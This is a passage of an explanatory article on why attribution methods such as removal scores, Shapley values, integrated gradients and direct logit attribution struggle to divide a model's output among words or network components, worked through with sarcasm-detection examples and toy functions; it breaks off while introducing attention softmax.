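# Why properties spread across a sentence or a neural network resist attribution to single words, neurons or components

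## What does it mean to attribute a model's output to its parts?

In machine learning, attribution means dividing a model's output among the parts that produced it. The parts can be the words of the input or pieces of the network, such as its artificial neurons, and an attribution method scores each one by how much it contributed to that output. Engineers use these scores to check why a classifier flagged a comment, and researchers use them to look for the mechanism behind a large language model's behaviour. How much the scores can be trusted depends on how the model combines its parts. If it simply adds them up, the division is exact. Sarcasm is a useful test of the harder cases because the words in a sarcastic remark are often harmless individually.

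### A model that only adds

Logistic regression, an old and simple kind of classifier, is the case where attribution works perfectly. For sarcasm it has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to "sarcastic", $x_i$ is the number of times word $i$ occurs in the text, $w_i$ is the weight that training has given to that word, and $b$ is a constant. The left-hand side is the log-odds. Word $i$ contributes $w_ix_i$ to it. Delete one occurrence of the word and the log-odds change by exactly $w_i$, whatever else the text contains. A model whose output is a constant plus one separate contribution per word is an additive model. Even here the scores have a reference point, or baseline: each contribution compares the text with the same text minus the word.

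Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli (2017), in *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm*, trained classifiers of this kind on comments from Reddit, where many writers end a sarcastic comment with the tag "/s". Their corpus, SARC, holds 533 million comments from 2009 to 2017, of which about 1.3 million carry the tag. They kept only comments by people who had already used the tag, since other writers might be sarcastic without knowing the convention. They also excluded all replies beneath a sarcastic comment, because these tend to continue the joke without a tag.

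The task was to pick the sarcastic one of two replies to the same comment. The classifier scored each reply separately, without seeing the conversation, and picked the one with the higher score. (The constant $b$ is the same for both replies, so it cancels.) The bag-of-words version counted single words, and the bag-of-bigrams version, which the published weights come from, also counted pairs of neighbouring words. The strongest signs of sarcasm included "obviously" at 1.79, "clearly" at 1.66, the pair "so fun" at 1.49 and "totally" at 1.39. The smiley :) at −1.37, "lol" at −1.00 and "why" at −0.96 counted against sarcasm.

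Take an invented reply, "Obviously the senator totally read the bill :)". Its three features with published weights contribute

$$1.79 + 1.39 - 1.37 = 1.81,$$

which multiplies the odds of "sarcastic" by about six. Suppose the rival reply is "lol why would he", with −1.00 − 0.96 = −1.96. The first reply then leads by 3.77, and it wins unless the unpublished weights of the remaining words and pairs outweigh that lead. Strike out the smiley and its −1.37 goes too, which takes the published part of the score to 3.18. The pairs complicate this slightly. Removing "so" from "so fun" also removes the 1.49 that belongs to the pair, and nothing in the model divides that sum between the two words.

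The classifiers did rather well, as the percentages of correct choices show:

| Method | All of Reddit | Politics threads |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Bag-of-words | 73.2 | 75.9 |
| Bag-of-bigrams | 75.8 | 76.5 |
| Average human | 81.6 | 83.0 |
| Majority of five humans | 92.0 | 85.0 |

On politics, a model that adds up word weights came within about seven points of the average person. The comparison is imperfect, because the five evaluators saw the whole conversation and judged only 100 pairs, so one person's score has a sampling error of nearly four points. Still, the model's score of 76%, against 50% for guessing, leaves little doubt that individual words carry much of the signal. Adding pairs of words raised the score by 2.6 points on Reddit as a whole but by only 0.6 on politics, a gain that may be noise.

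### What the word weights leave out

Linguists distinguish irony markers from irony factors, which helps in interpreting these numbers. Ghosh and Muresan (2018), in *With 1 follower I must be AWESOME :P*, take the distinction from earlier work by Salvatore Attardo and Christian Burgers. A marker is a clue that alerts the reader to irony, such as an interjection, a tag question or a capitalised word, and a writer can delete it and still be ironic. A factor is essential to the irony. The main one, according to *Interpreting Verbal Irony* (2019), is a clash between the literal evaluation and its context, usually positive words about a negative situation. *Was that Sarcasm?* (Bagga, Bernard and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "I love being ignored". "Obviously" and "totally" look much more like markers than factors.

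Ghosh and Muresan gave a linear classifier only the markers and tested it on Reddit replies, half of them sarcastic. It caught 49% of the sarcastic replies and correctly labeled 82% of the others as not sarcastic, for an accuracy of about 65%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 76%, because the replies were longer than those in the pair-picking task and the classifier judged them one at a time. The result does suggest that a classifier using only a list of conventional markers does better than chance but misses about half of the sarcasm.

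No set of word weights could determine whether some comments are ironic. Wallace, Choe and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent (so Computers Probably do, too)*, had three students label 3,020 Reddit comments and let them ask for the surrounding thread or the linked page when they couldn't decide from the text alone. The students asked for this context for 30% of comments on average. One comment congratulated Senator Ted Cruz on his "talkathon" in a forum for conservatives, which made it look sincere. Only the writer's history of deriding Cruz showed that it was ironic. The same sentence from an admirer would be a compliment, but an additive word model must give it the same score in both cases because the words are the same.

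The study also found that a classifier based mainly on word counts had about 2.6 times the odds of error on comments for which the students had wanted context, after adjusting for whether the comment was ironic. So the 76% on SARC is good evidence that markers and other telling words correlate with the "/s" tag, but little evidence that the classifier detects the clash between praise and situation. The weights for "love" and "ignored" can each be right on average, but neither can depend on whether the other word is present.

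### The parts of a transformer

Today's language models are transformers, which let the effect of one word depend on another. Bagga and colleagues report strong results for them on the politics subset of SARC. Transformers also have many more kinds of parts that one might attribute an output to.

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers (a vector), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each token position, so the vector at any point is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

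A layer has two stages: attention mixes information across tokens, then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately (Ladner and Althoff, 2026, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*). The attention stage consists of several heads working in parallel. At each token position, a head computes how much weight to give each position it has access to, combines information from those positions in that proportion, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The MLP stage consists of neurons. In the basic design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a nonlinear function to get a single number, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number back to the stream. "Activation" also refers to the vectors that heads and layers produce on a given input.

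Only attention heads move information from one token to another. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, which can at best predict the next token from the current one. Before a model can compute anything from "love" and "ignored" together in "I love being ignored", some head has to bring information about both words into the same vector.

After the last layer, a linear map turns the stream into output scores, or logits. Because the stream is a sum and the map is linear, the score splits too. Leaving constants aside,

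$$F = u\cdot e + \sum_{\text{heads}} u\cdot h + \sum_{\text{neurons}} a_j\,(u\cdot v_j)$$

where $e$ is the embedding at the position that yields the output, $h$ is what a head adds there, $a_j$ and $v_j$ are the activation and the fixed vector of neuron $j$, and $u$ is the vector by which the output map computes the score in question. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, single out this additive structure as the thing that makes it possible to divide a prediction among components. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes the resulting method, direct logit attribution, which goes down to single heads and neurons. The formula omits normalisation, a rescaling step whose size depends on the whole vector, so in a real model the division is exact only if one holds that scale fixed.

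This formula resembles logistic regression, with heads and neurons in place of words, but its later terms depend on the earlier ones, whereas removing a word from the word model leaves the other terms unchanged. Suppose an early head adds 0.2 to the score directly, and a later neuron adds 3.0 but is active only if it receives the head's output. The formula attributes 0.2 to the head, but removing the head lowers the score by 3.2. Both numbers are correct, because 0.2 measures only the head's direct contribution, while 3.2 also includes its effect through the neuron.

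The way to get the 3.2 is to intervene: run the model, force one activation to a different value partway through, let the rest of the computation continue, and compare the outputs. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the effect of setting an activation $o$ to the value $\tilde{o}$ is

$$\Delta F = F(\text{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o).$$

If $\tilde{o}$ is zero or an average value, the intervention is an ablation. If it comes from a run on another input, the intervention is activation patching. The experiment is necessary because a later layer may cancel what a very active component has added, so the size of an activation is not a reliable measure of its effect. In the additive word model, the experiment is unnecessary because deleting a word gives the same answer as reading off its weight.

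### Three senses of "distributed"

When people call a property like sarcasm "distributed", they may mean that it is spread over the words of the input. The clash in "I love being ignored" belongs to the whole phrase, and no part of it belongs to "love" or "ignored" alone. This is a fact about the language and doesn't depend on neural networks.

They may instead mean that it is encoded across the neurons of one layer. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, gave the classic definition, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each entity and each unit helps represent many entities. Olah (2023), in a note also titled *Distributed Representations*, argues that this definition covers two rather different arrangements. In composition, one neuron might stand for green and another for square, and a green square activates both, so each neuron still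 has a plain meaning. In superposition, a layer represents more items than it has neurons. Four neurons that are either on or off have sixteen possible patterns, enough for sixteen coloured shapes, but then you can learn little about colour or shape from a single neuron. Language models show signs of superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers have repeatedly found individual neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

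Or they may mean that the computation is spread over layers and heads. Zhang and colleagues describe an example from work on factual recall, in which a model completes a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle". MLPs in early layers retrieve the fact at the tokens of the name, and attention in later layers carries it to the end of the sentence. This is the least understood of the three cases. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists superposition within attention blocks and superposition across layers among its unanswered questions.

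How many neurons a network uses to encode something doesn't determine how easily its output can be attributed to single words. If one neuron were active exactly when the sentence is sarcastic, the code for sarcasm would be fully local, but it would be no easier to work out how much "love" and "ignored" each contributed. A network might also spread its code for the word "obviously" over hundreds of neurons, and an additive rule could still give that word an exact score.

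It can also be unclear whether an attribution explains the sarcasm of a text or a model's internal representation of that sarcasm. The sarcasm of a text depends on its writer and its setting, as the Cruz comment shows. The model's representation, if it has one, is a pattern in its activations, and finding it is harder than it sounds. Olah points out that in a layer with a separate neuron for every pairing of colour and shape, a linear readout can predict "red" even though nothing in the layer represents red as such. A readout could likewise predict "sarcastic" in a model that has no representation of sarcasm as such.

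Attribution scores divide up a model's output, and the output label is different from the property it stands for. In SARC, the classifiers learned to predict the "/s" tag, which is an imperfect stand-in for sarcasm. Khodak and colleagues checked 500 untagged comments by hand and found that 2% were clearly sarcastic, while only 0.25% of the corpus carries the tag. If that small sample is representative, untagged sarcasm outnumbers tagged sarcasm by about eight to one. That may be why the smiley has a negative weight. Many readers would take a smiley after "the senator totally read the bill" as reinforcing the sarcasm, but a writer who has already added one may see no need for "/s" as well. The weight of −1.37 would then describe the smiley's effect on the classifier's output exactly but be a poor guide to its effect on the sentence.

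## Why can a sarcastic sentence not be scored word by word?

An additive model has to give "love" the same score in "I love this song" and "I love being ignored". Other models can let the word's effect depend on the rest of the sentence, but then the score no longer clearly belongs to "love". This difficulty arises with only two inputs, so a reader can work through it by hand.

### Sarcasm as incongruity

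In *Harnessing Context Incongruity for Sarcasm Detection*, Joshi, Sharma and Bhattacharyya (2015) call the clash behind sarcasm incongruity and distinguish two forms of it. Explicit incongruity pairs an openly positive word with an openly negative one, such as "love" and "ignored". In implicit incongruity, one side of the clash has no such word. Their example is someone who loves a paper "so much that I made a doggy bag out of it". "Love" is the only word with an obvious polarity, and the reader has to work out what the doggy bag implies about the paper.

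The implicit form seems to be more common. Joshi and colleagues found, by a count they call crude, that about 11% of 18,141 sarcastic tweets contained both a positive and a negative word. They also read 50 sarcastic tweets and found explicit incongruity in 10. Fifty is a small sample, but both figures suggest that a dictionary of positive and negative words would miss most of the clashes. It would also wrongly flag sincere sentences such as "The movie starts slow but the climax is great", which contains both a negative and a positive word.

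Half of the clash may be outside the text, as with the comment about Ted Cruz. *The Role of Conversation Context for Sarcasm Detection in Online Interactions* (Ghosh, Fabbri and Muresan, 2017) tested how much the preceding conversation helps a classifier. On the paper's Twitter data, a neural network that read only the reply had an F1 score of 65 on the sarcastic class (F1 combines the share of replies labelled sarcastic that really are with the share of sarcastic replies found). A network that also used the earlier conversation reached 76. A linear classifier gained only about one point from the same context. This is consistent with context helping mainly when a model can relate it to the reply, but the comparison isn't clean because the two kinds of model also represented words differently.

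### Models built to compare words

If sarcasm is a clash between words, one remedy is to give the model features based on pairs of words. Joshi and colleagues designed such features by hand, including the number of times a positive word is followed by a negative one or the reverse. Adding all their incongruity features raised the F-score from 0.842 to 0.888 on one set of tweets and from 0.568 to 0.640 on forum posts. These gains are less impressive than they look because four fifths of the tweets and half of the posts were sarcastic. A classifier that labelled everything sarcastic would have scored about 0.889 and 0.667, assuming that the F-scores refer to the sarcastic class. Better evidence is that their system scored 0.61, against 0.51 for the best earlier system.

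Tay, Luu and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning with Sarcasm by Reading In-between*, built the comparison into a neural network. The recurrent networks of the time read a sentence one word at a time and had no step that set "love" directly against "ignored". Their network computes a score for every pair of words,

$$s_{ij} = W[w_i; w_j] + b,$$

where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the vectors for the two words and the brackets lay them end to end. Each word then gets an attention weight that depends on its highest pair score. The weighted sum of the word vectors goes to the classifier together with the output of an ordinary recurrent network. A second version, MIARN, inserts a nonlinear step into the pair score. On six datasets MIARN was between 1.5 and 6.7 percentage points more accurate than an additive baseline, which summed the word vectors and applied logistic regression.

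These networks' improvement over the baseline probably came mostly from something other than a true comparison of the words in each pair, perhaps from the layers after the pair score. The simple version scores a pair with a linear function of two word vectors laid end to end, which is one term for the first word plus one term for the second. "Love" therefore adds the same amount to its pair score with "ignored" as it would with "pizza". Only MIARN's nonlinear step lets one word's effect on the pair score depend on the other. Yet the simple version came within about 1.5 points of MIARN on five of the datasets and beat it by 1.5 points on the sixth.

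Tay and colleagues also show that in "I totally love being ignored!!", MIARN's attention focused on "love" and "ignored", while a more standard attention network put all its weight on the exclamation marks. This is only one sentence, and attention weights are a poor substitute for attribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that in a recurrent network with attention, a word can also influence the output through the network's memory. High weights on both words also don't show what the network does with the combination.

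Transformers have since taken over this work, and they don't need purpose-built pair scores. One method that Bagga and colleagues describe adds "Actually" and a blank after "I love being ignored". If the model fills the blank with "kidding", the method counts that as a sign of sarcasm. The output then depends on the whole sentence, and how much each word contributed remains an open question.

### Three scores for a two-word model

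Let $x_1$ be 1 if a text contains "love" and 0 if it doesn't, and let $x_2$ do the same for "being ignored", taken as a single unit. Suppose that a model computes the speaker's sentiment as

$$f = x_1 - 2x_1x_2.$$

An empty text gives 0, "love" alone gives 1, "being ignored" alone gives 0, and the two together give −1. In this model, "being ignored" only reverses "love". A realistic model would also make "being ignored" somewhat negative on its own, but an extra term $-cx_2$ would only lower the phrase's score by $c$ under each of the methods below. An attribution for the full sentence has to account for the fall from 0 for the empty text to −1.

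The removal score is the simplest method. Take a word out and see how much the output depended on it:

$$r_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i).$$

This gives

$$r_1 = f(1,1) - f(0,1) = -1 - 0 = -1,$$
$$r_2 = f(1,1) - f(1,0) = -1 - 1 = -2.$$

Both numbers correctly predict the effect of a deletion, but they add up to −3, and the output fell by only 1. Deleting either word removes the entire reversal of "love", so each removal score includes all of it.

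Shapley values avoid this double counting. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it jointly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them the basis of SHAP, a family of methods for explaining predictions. For a text whose words form the set $N$, of size $n$, the Shapley value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big],$$

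where $f(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are present. The factorials count orderings. You build the text up from nothing in every possible order, note how much the output changes when word $i$ arrives, and take the average. With two words there are two orders, so

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12[f(1,0)-f(0,0)] + \tfrac12[f(1,1)-f(0,1)] = \tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(-1) = 0,$$
$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12[f(0,1)-f(0,0)] + \tfrac12[f(1,1)-f(1,0)] = \tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(-2) = -1.$$

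Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, brings in all the words at once and gradually. It moves in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and adds up the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to each input along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

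From the baseline $(0,0)$ to the full sentence $(1,1)$, the line passes through the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$. There the gradient is $1-2\alpha$ for "love" and $-2\alpha$ for "being ignored", so

$$\text{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 (1-2\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0, \qquad \text{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 (-2\alpha)\,d\alpha = -1.$$

The scores from both methods now add up to −1, as they should. But "love" gets a score of zero, even though deleting it changes the output from −1 to 0. This happens because its positive and negative effects cancel. Adding "love" first raises the output by 1, while adding it second lowers the output by 1. Along the straight line, its gradient is positive for the first half and negative for the second.

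Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, give a similar example with numerical data. Their function is $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, where the inputs are standardised and have a correlation of 0.3. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.7$, the first input's own effect is 0.4 and its half of the joint effect is −0.4, so its SHAP value is zero. They call this "quite misleading" because the input clearly affects the output.

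When the inputs are words, integrated gradients also depends on points along the line that correspond to no text, such as $(0.5, 0.5)$, where "love" is half present. (For real text models, Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline of all-zero word vectors and acknowledge that it isn't a valid input.) Replacing $f$ with $x_1 - 2x_1^2x_2$ leaves the output for all four texts unchanged but changes the integrated gradients to −1/3 and −2/3. The Shapley values stay at 0 and −1 because they depend only on the outputs for the four texts.

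### A twin in which "love" does nothing

Now take a second model, $g = -x_2$. It is additive, and "love" has no effect on it in any text. Its scores for the full sentence are easy to compute, since "being ignored" always contributes −1:

| Score for the full sentence | "love" in $f$ | "being ignored" in $f$ | "love" in $g$ | "being ignored" in $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
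| Shapley value | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The Shapley values and integrated gradients are the same for both models, so the scores 0 and −1 don't show whether "love" is irrelevant to the model or is what "being ignored" reverses. Removal scores differ between the two models, which is an advantage even though they add up to the wrong total.

The difference $f - g$ equals 1 when exactly one of the two expressions is present and 0 otherwise. Adding a hundred times that difference to $g$ would not change either expression's Shapley value or integrated gradient for the full sentence. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) likewise conclude that different functions of any number of inputs can have the same Shapley values, and that one cannot tell from a single value whether it reflects an input's own effect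 or a mixture of joint effects.

The function $g$ also arises from attribution itself. Lundberg and Lee describe an attribution as a small additive model, called a surrogate model, that stands in for the complicated one. Its constant is the baseline output and its weights are the scores. With Shapley values as the scores, the surrogate for $f$ at the full sentence is $0 + 0\cdot x_1 - 1\cdot x_2$, which is $g$.

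How good an imitation can an additive model be? If all four texts count equally, the least-squares fit to $f$ is $\tfrac12 - x_2$:

| Text | $f$ | $g$ | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "love" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "being ignored" | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| both | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

The mean of $f$ is 0 and its variance is $(0+1+0+1)/4 = 0.5$. The best fit is off by 0.5 on every text, which leaves a variance of 0.25, so it explains half of the variance. Its weights are again 0 and −1. $g$ is right on the empty text and the full sentence but off by 1 on the other two texts. Its total squared error is 2, the same as answering 0 for every text.

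An additive model explains half the variance of $f$ and all the variance of $g$, so its fit distinguishes the two functions, which the scores failed to do. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) recommends a practical version of this check, which is to train an additive model on the same task and be wary of SHAP values there if it can't match the accuracy of the model you want to explain. The check is sensible, but it gives a warning about the task as a whole, not about any particular sentence.

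One can also compare scores across several texts. In the text that contains only "love", the word scores 1 under $f$ and 0 under $g$, so someone who looked at both texts would notice that $f$ depends on "love". Hiabu and colleagues answer that the value for the individual case is still misleading. That seems right if the purpose is to explain one flagged comment, but the reply is stronger for an audit of a model over thousands of comments.

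### Dividing what belongs to the pair

"Love" alone raises the output by 1, and "being ignored" alone doesn't change it. If these effects added up, the full sentence would score 1. It scores −1, and the difference of −2 is the interaction, the part of a joint effect that the separate effects don't account for. Removing either expression removes the whole interaction.

To get one score per word, we have to divide the −2 between "love" and "being ignored". Assigning all of it to "being ignored" gives scores of 1 and −2, which treats "love" as real praise that the situation then reverses. Assigning all of it to "love" gives −1 and 0, which treats "love" as a hostile word in this sentence. An equal division gives 0 and −1. Each pair adds up to −1, and nothing in the model's outputs favours one over another. The gradient method also gives the first two pairs if you replace its straight line with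 a path that brings in one expression completely before the other. Sundararajan and colleagues note that every such path defines its own attribution method, and that all of them have the correct total.

Geneticists debated this problem long before language models existed. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) argues that when causes interact to produce a single event, it is "conceptually impossible" to assign each of them a quantity. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can count each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out how much of the wall each man built by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. The additive word model is like the first case because each word's contribution can be counted separately, whereas the words in $f$ interact, so its score can't be divided among them.

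The usual response, in genetics as elsewhere, is to ask how much of the variation in a population goes with each cause, instead of asking about the single event. Lewontin objects that the answer then depends on the population, and the toy model supports him. When all four texts are equally common, "love" alone accounts for none of the variance in $f$, "being ignored" accounts for half, and the interaction accounts for the other half. If "being ignored" instead appears in only a tenth of texts, independently of "love", which still appears in half, the share of "love" rises to 47% and the other two fall to about 26% each, although the model is the same. Lewontin makes an exception only for the additive case.

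### What the equal split is an answer to

Defenders of the Shapley value argue that it follows from principles that are individually hard to reject. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) lists the four classical principles. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the total change, and symmetry requires equal scores for inputs that play interchangeable roles. The null player condition gives zero to an input that never changes the output. Additivity requires that if a model is the sum of two others, each input's score is the sum of its scores in those two.

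These principles allow only one set of scores for the toy model. Write $f$ as the sum of $x_1$ and $-2x_1x_2$. The first part doesn't depend on "being ignored", so that phrase gets 0 and "love" gets 1. Swapping the two inputs doesn't change the second part, so they share the −2 equally. Adding the parts gives "love" a score of 0 and "being ignored" a score of −1. Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from slightly different principles. The main one is consistency, which requires that a word's score not fall if the model changes so that the word's effect stays the same or grows in every context. They infer that any additive attribution method that departs from Shapley values either violates consistency or produces scores that don't sum to the correct total. This is a substantial argument against inventing a split to suit one's intuitions about a sentence.

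The weak point in the derivation is the symmetry axiom. The two factors are interchangeable in the product $x_1x_2$, but a reader of "I love being ignored" takes "love" as an evaluation the speaker doesn't mean and "being ignored" as a situation the speaker really is complaining about. The axiom concerns roles in a formula, so it would be a coincidence if it also correctly measured how much each expression contributes to the irony.

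The uniqueness has limits even mathematically. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is smaller and so sets the minimum all along the line from baseline to input. The Shapley value attributes half to each input. Both methods rest on axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the results "somewhat subjective", even though integrated gradients is their own method. *Aumann-SHAP* calls the equal split "less informative" and refines it by dividing each input's change into many small steps. As the steps get smaller, the result approaches that of a path method like integrated gradients. This refinement would not change the result for $f$, since integrated gradients already gives 0 and −1.

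The scores also depend on what it means for a word to be absent, which the axioms don't specify. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result holds only for a given function that assigns an output to each subset of inputs. The calculations above deleted missing words, whereas SHAP averages over the values a missing input might have had. Suppose each expression is present half the time, independently of the other. The SHAP scores for $f$ are then −1/4 for "love" and −3/4 for "being ignored", while those for $g$ are 0 and −1/2. The two functions no longer have the same scores, but $f$ now shares its scores with another additive function, $1 - 0.5x_1 - 1.5x_2$, in which "love" always lowers the output.

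The equal split measures how much each word would change the output, on average, when it is added, if the words of this sentence were added in random order. This is a reasonable measure when a fixed total has to be shared out, as when partners divide a profit. But someone deciding whether to delete "love" from the sentence needs to know that the output would rise from −1 to 0, and this change is the removal score with its sign reversed. Someone who suspects that the model misses the sarcasm needs the output for "love" without "being ignored", which none of the three scores gives separately.

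## What has been proved about the limits of per-word scores?

The functions $f$ and $g$ have the same Shapley values at "I love being ignored", although only $f$ uses "love". These are toy functions, but there are also general theorems about attribution scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods can fail to reveal how a model behaves near an input. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, proved that a simplified transformer can't be an additive model, except in trivial cases. Both results are narrower than they sound, and neither specifically concerns the clash that makes a sentence sarcastic.

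### Same score, opposite behaviour

Suppose that a comment contains three exclamation marks and that an attribution method gives them a score of 3 towards "sarcastic". A moderator wants to know whether a fourth would raise the model's output or lower it. Bilodeau and colleagues study inferences of this kind, from an attribution to the model's behaviour close to the input. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is another name for efficiency, the principle that the scores add up to the total change:

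$$\sum_i \phi_i(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X')],$$

where $X'$ is the baseline, either one fixed text or a random draw from many. Linearity corresponds to the additivity principle behind Shapley values. Its effect here is that when a model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input's score comes from its own function alone.

Take two invented models in which the number of exclamation marks makes the following contribution to the output:

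| Exclamation marks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Model B | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Model B might have learned that a single exclamation mark signals sarcasm and a long row of them signals real excitement. The score for three exclamation marks, measured against a text with none, is 3 − 0 = 3 in both models. But a fourth mark raises model A's output and lowers model B's.

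The moderator sees only the 3, so any rule she uses to interpret it must treat A and B alike. If the rule makes her answer "it would rise" with probability $q$, she is right about A with probability $q$ and right about B with probability $1-q$. She would do equally well by ignoring the score and tossing a coin with that bias.

Bilodeau and colleagues put this in the language of hypothesis testing. The sensitivity of a rule is the lowest probability, over all models in which some effect is present, that the rule detects it. Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all models without the effect, that the rule correctly reports its absence. Random guessing achieves a sum of exactly 1. The theorem is that for sufficiently rich classes of models, no rule for interpreting complete and linear scores does better:

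$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

The proof generalises the table. It starts with any two behaviours near the input, extends both functions towards the baseline, and adjusts them along the way so that their total change is the same. If the baseline is an average over many texts, as it usually is in SHAP, the proof adjusts the functions at points away from the input until their averages match. Neural networks are flexible enough to represent such functions.

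The theorem shows that a method can satisfy completeness and linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do, without supporting the inference people want to make. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim. Switching to another method with the same properties is unlikely to help much, because *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

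### How much of this applies to words

Models A and B contain no interactions between inputs. Each adds a function of the exclamation marks to functions of the other inputs, and the inference fails because the baseline is far from the comment and the function of the exclamation marks is nonlinear between them. With $f$ and $g$, each expression was either present or absent, and the problem came from how the expressions combined.

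This limits what the theorem adds for text. A word that is either present or absent has only two values, the one in the text and the one in the baseline, so there are no other values at which the model's output could vary. In an additive model, the word's score is exactly the effect of deleting it. The proof assumes continuous inputs, and its construction works for a discrete input only if that input has more than a few values. The theorem applies more naturally to integrated gradients on word vectors, which are continuous. There, the score compares the vector for "love" with a distant vector of zeros, and it doesn't necessarily show how the model's output changes if the vector moves slightly towards "adore".

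Bilodeau and colleagues also exempt two cases. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so its behaviour at the baseline carries over to the input. And if you care only about infinitesimally small changes, the plain gradient measures their effect by definition.

A bigger reservation is that sensitivity and specificity describe the worst model in the class. The theorem doesn't show how often training produces a model like B. A neural network could behave like B, but the only way to find out whether a particular classifier does is to test it.

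The paper recommends defining the task concretely and then querying the model. For example, you can find out what a fourth exclamation mark would do by adding one and running the model again. For continuous inputs, where infinitely many points are "nearby", you can run the model on a sample of them. A single word's removal score takes one extra run. This is good advice, but it depends on having a definite question, such as what happens if "love" is deleted. The question of how much of the sarcasm is due to "love" doesn't become clearer with more runs.

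### When a score rules something out

Whether the moderator should worry about model B depends on what she already knows about the model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) represent such background knowledge as the class of functions that the model might be. The model's prediction for one input narrows this class, and an explanation of that prediction may narrow it further. They call the explanation informative if it makes the remaining class strictly less complex. Their measure, Rademacher complexity, is how well the functions in a class can fit random labels.

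By this standard, SHAP is uninformative when the model could be a decision tree of any depth. The proof uses the fact that the SHAP values at an input depend only on the function's overall average and its values at points that share at least one coordinate with that input. A deep enough tree can fit any finite sample using tiny regions that avoid all those points, so fixing the SHAP values does not reduce its flexibility. The same holds for additive models whose components are deep trees, even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in additive models. Those contributions are correct at the given input but provide no information about other inputs.

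Extra information about the model can make these scores informative. SHAP becomes informative when the depth of the trees is limited. Gradients are uninformative over all differentiable functions but informative over functions whose gradients are bounded and can't change too fast. They are also informative over any differentiable function with bounded gradients if the provider of the explanation guarantees that it stays stable in a neighbourhood of the input.

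Günther and colleagues conclude that without such information, current explanations of single predictions are "meaningless". That seems too strong, because their definition would also classify a perfectly accurate deletion test as uninformative. In a rich class of functions on a continuous space, knowing the output at one more point doesn't reduce the ability to fit random labels, but someone who wanted to know the output at that point has still learned it. The proof for SHAP also doesn't transfer directly to word counts. It needs points that share no coordinate with the input, but almost any two comments have the same count, zero, for most words in the vocabulary.

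Correlated words cause a separate problem when a model is retrained. Suppose that "obviously" and "totally" nearly always occur together. One training run may put most of the weight on "obviously" and the next on "totally", and the two models will predict equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete under such collinearity. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when the weight shifts, so it isn't stable, and completeness rules out leaving the two words tied. The core proof takes four lines, and the proof assistant Lean has verified it. Even the additive classifiers trained on SARC are open to this problem.

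### Attention takes averages

The result of Leemann and colleagues is specific to transformers. An attention head gives each token $j$ a raw score $a_j$ and converts the raw scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}.$$

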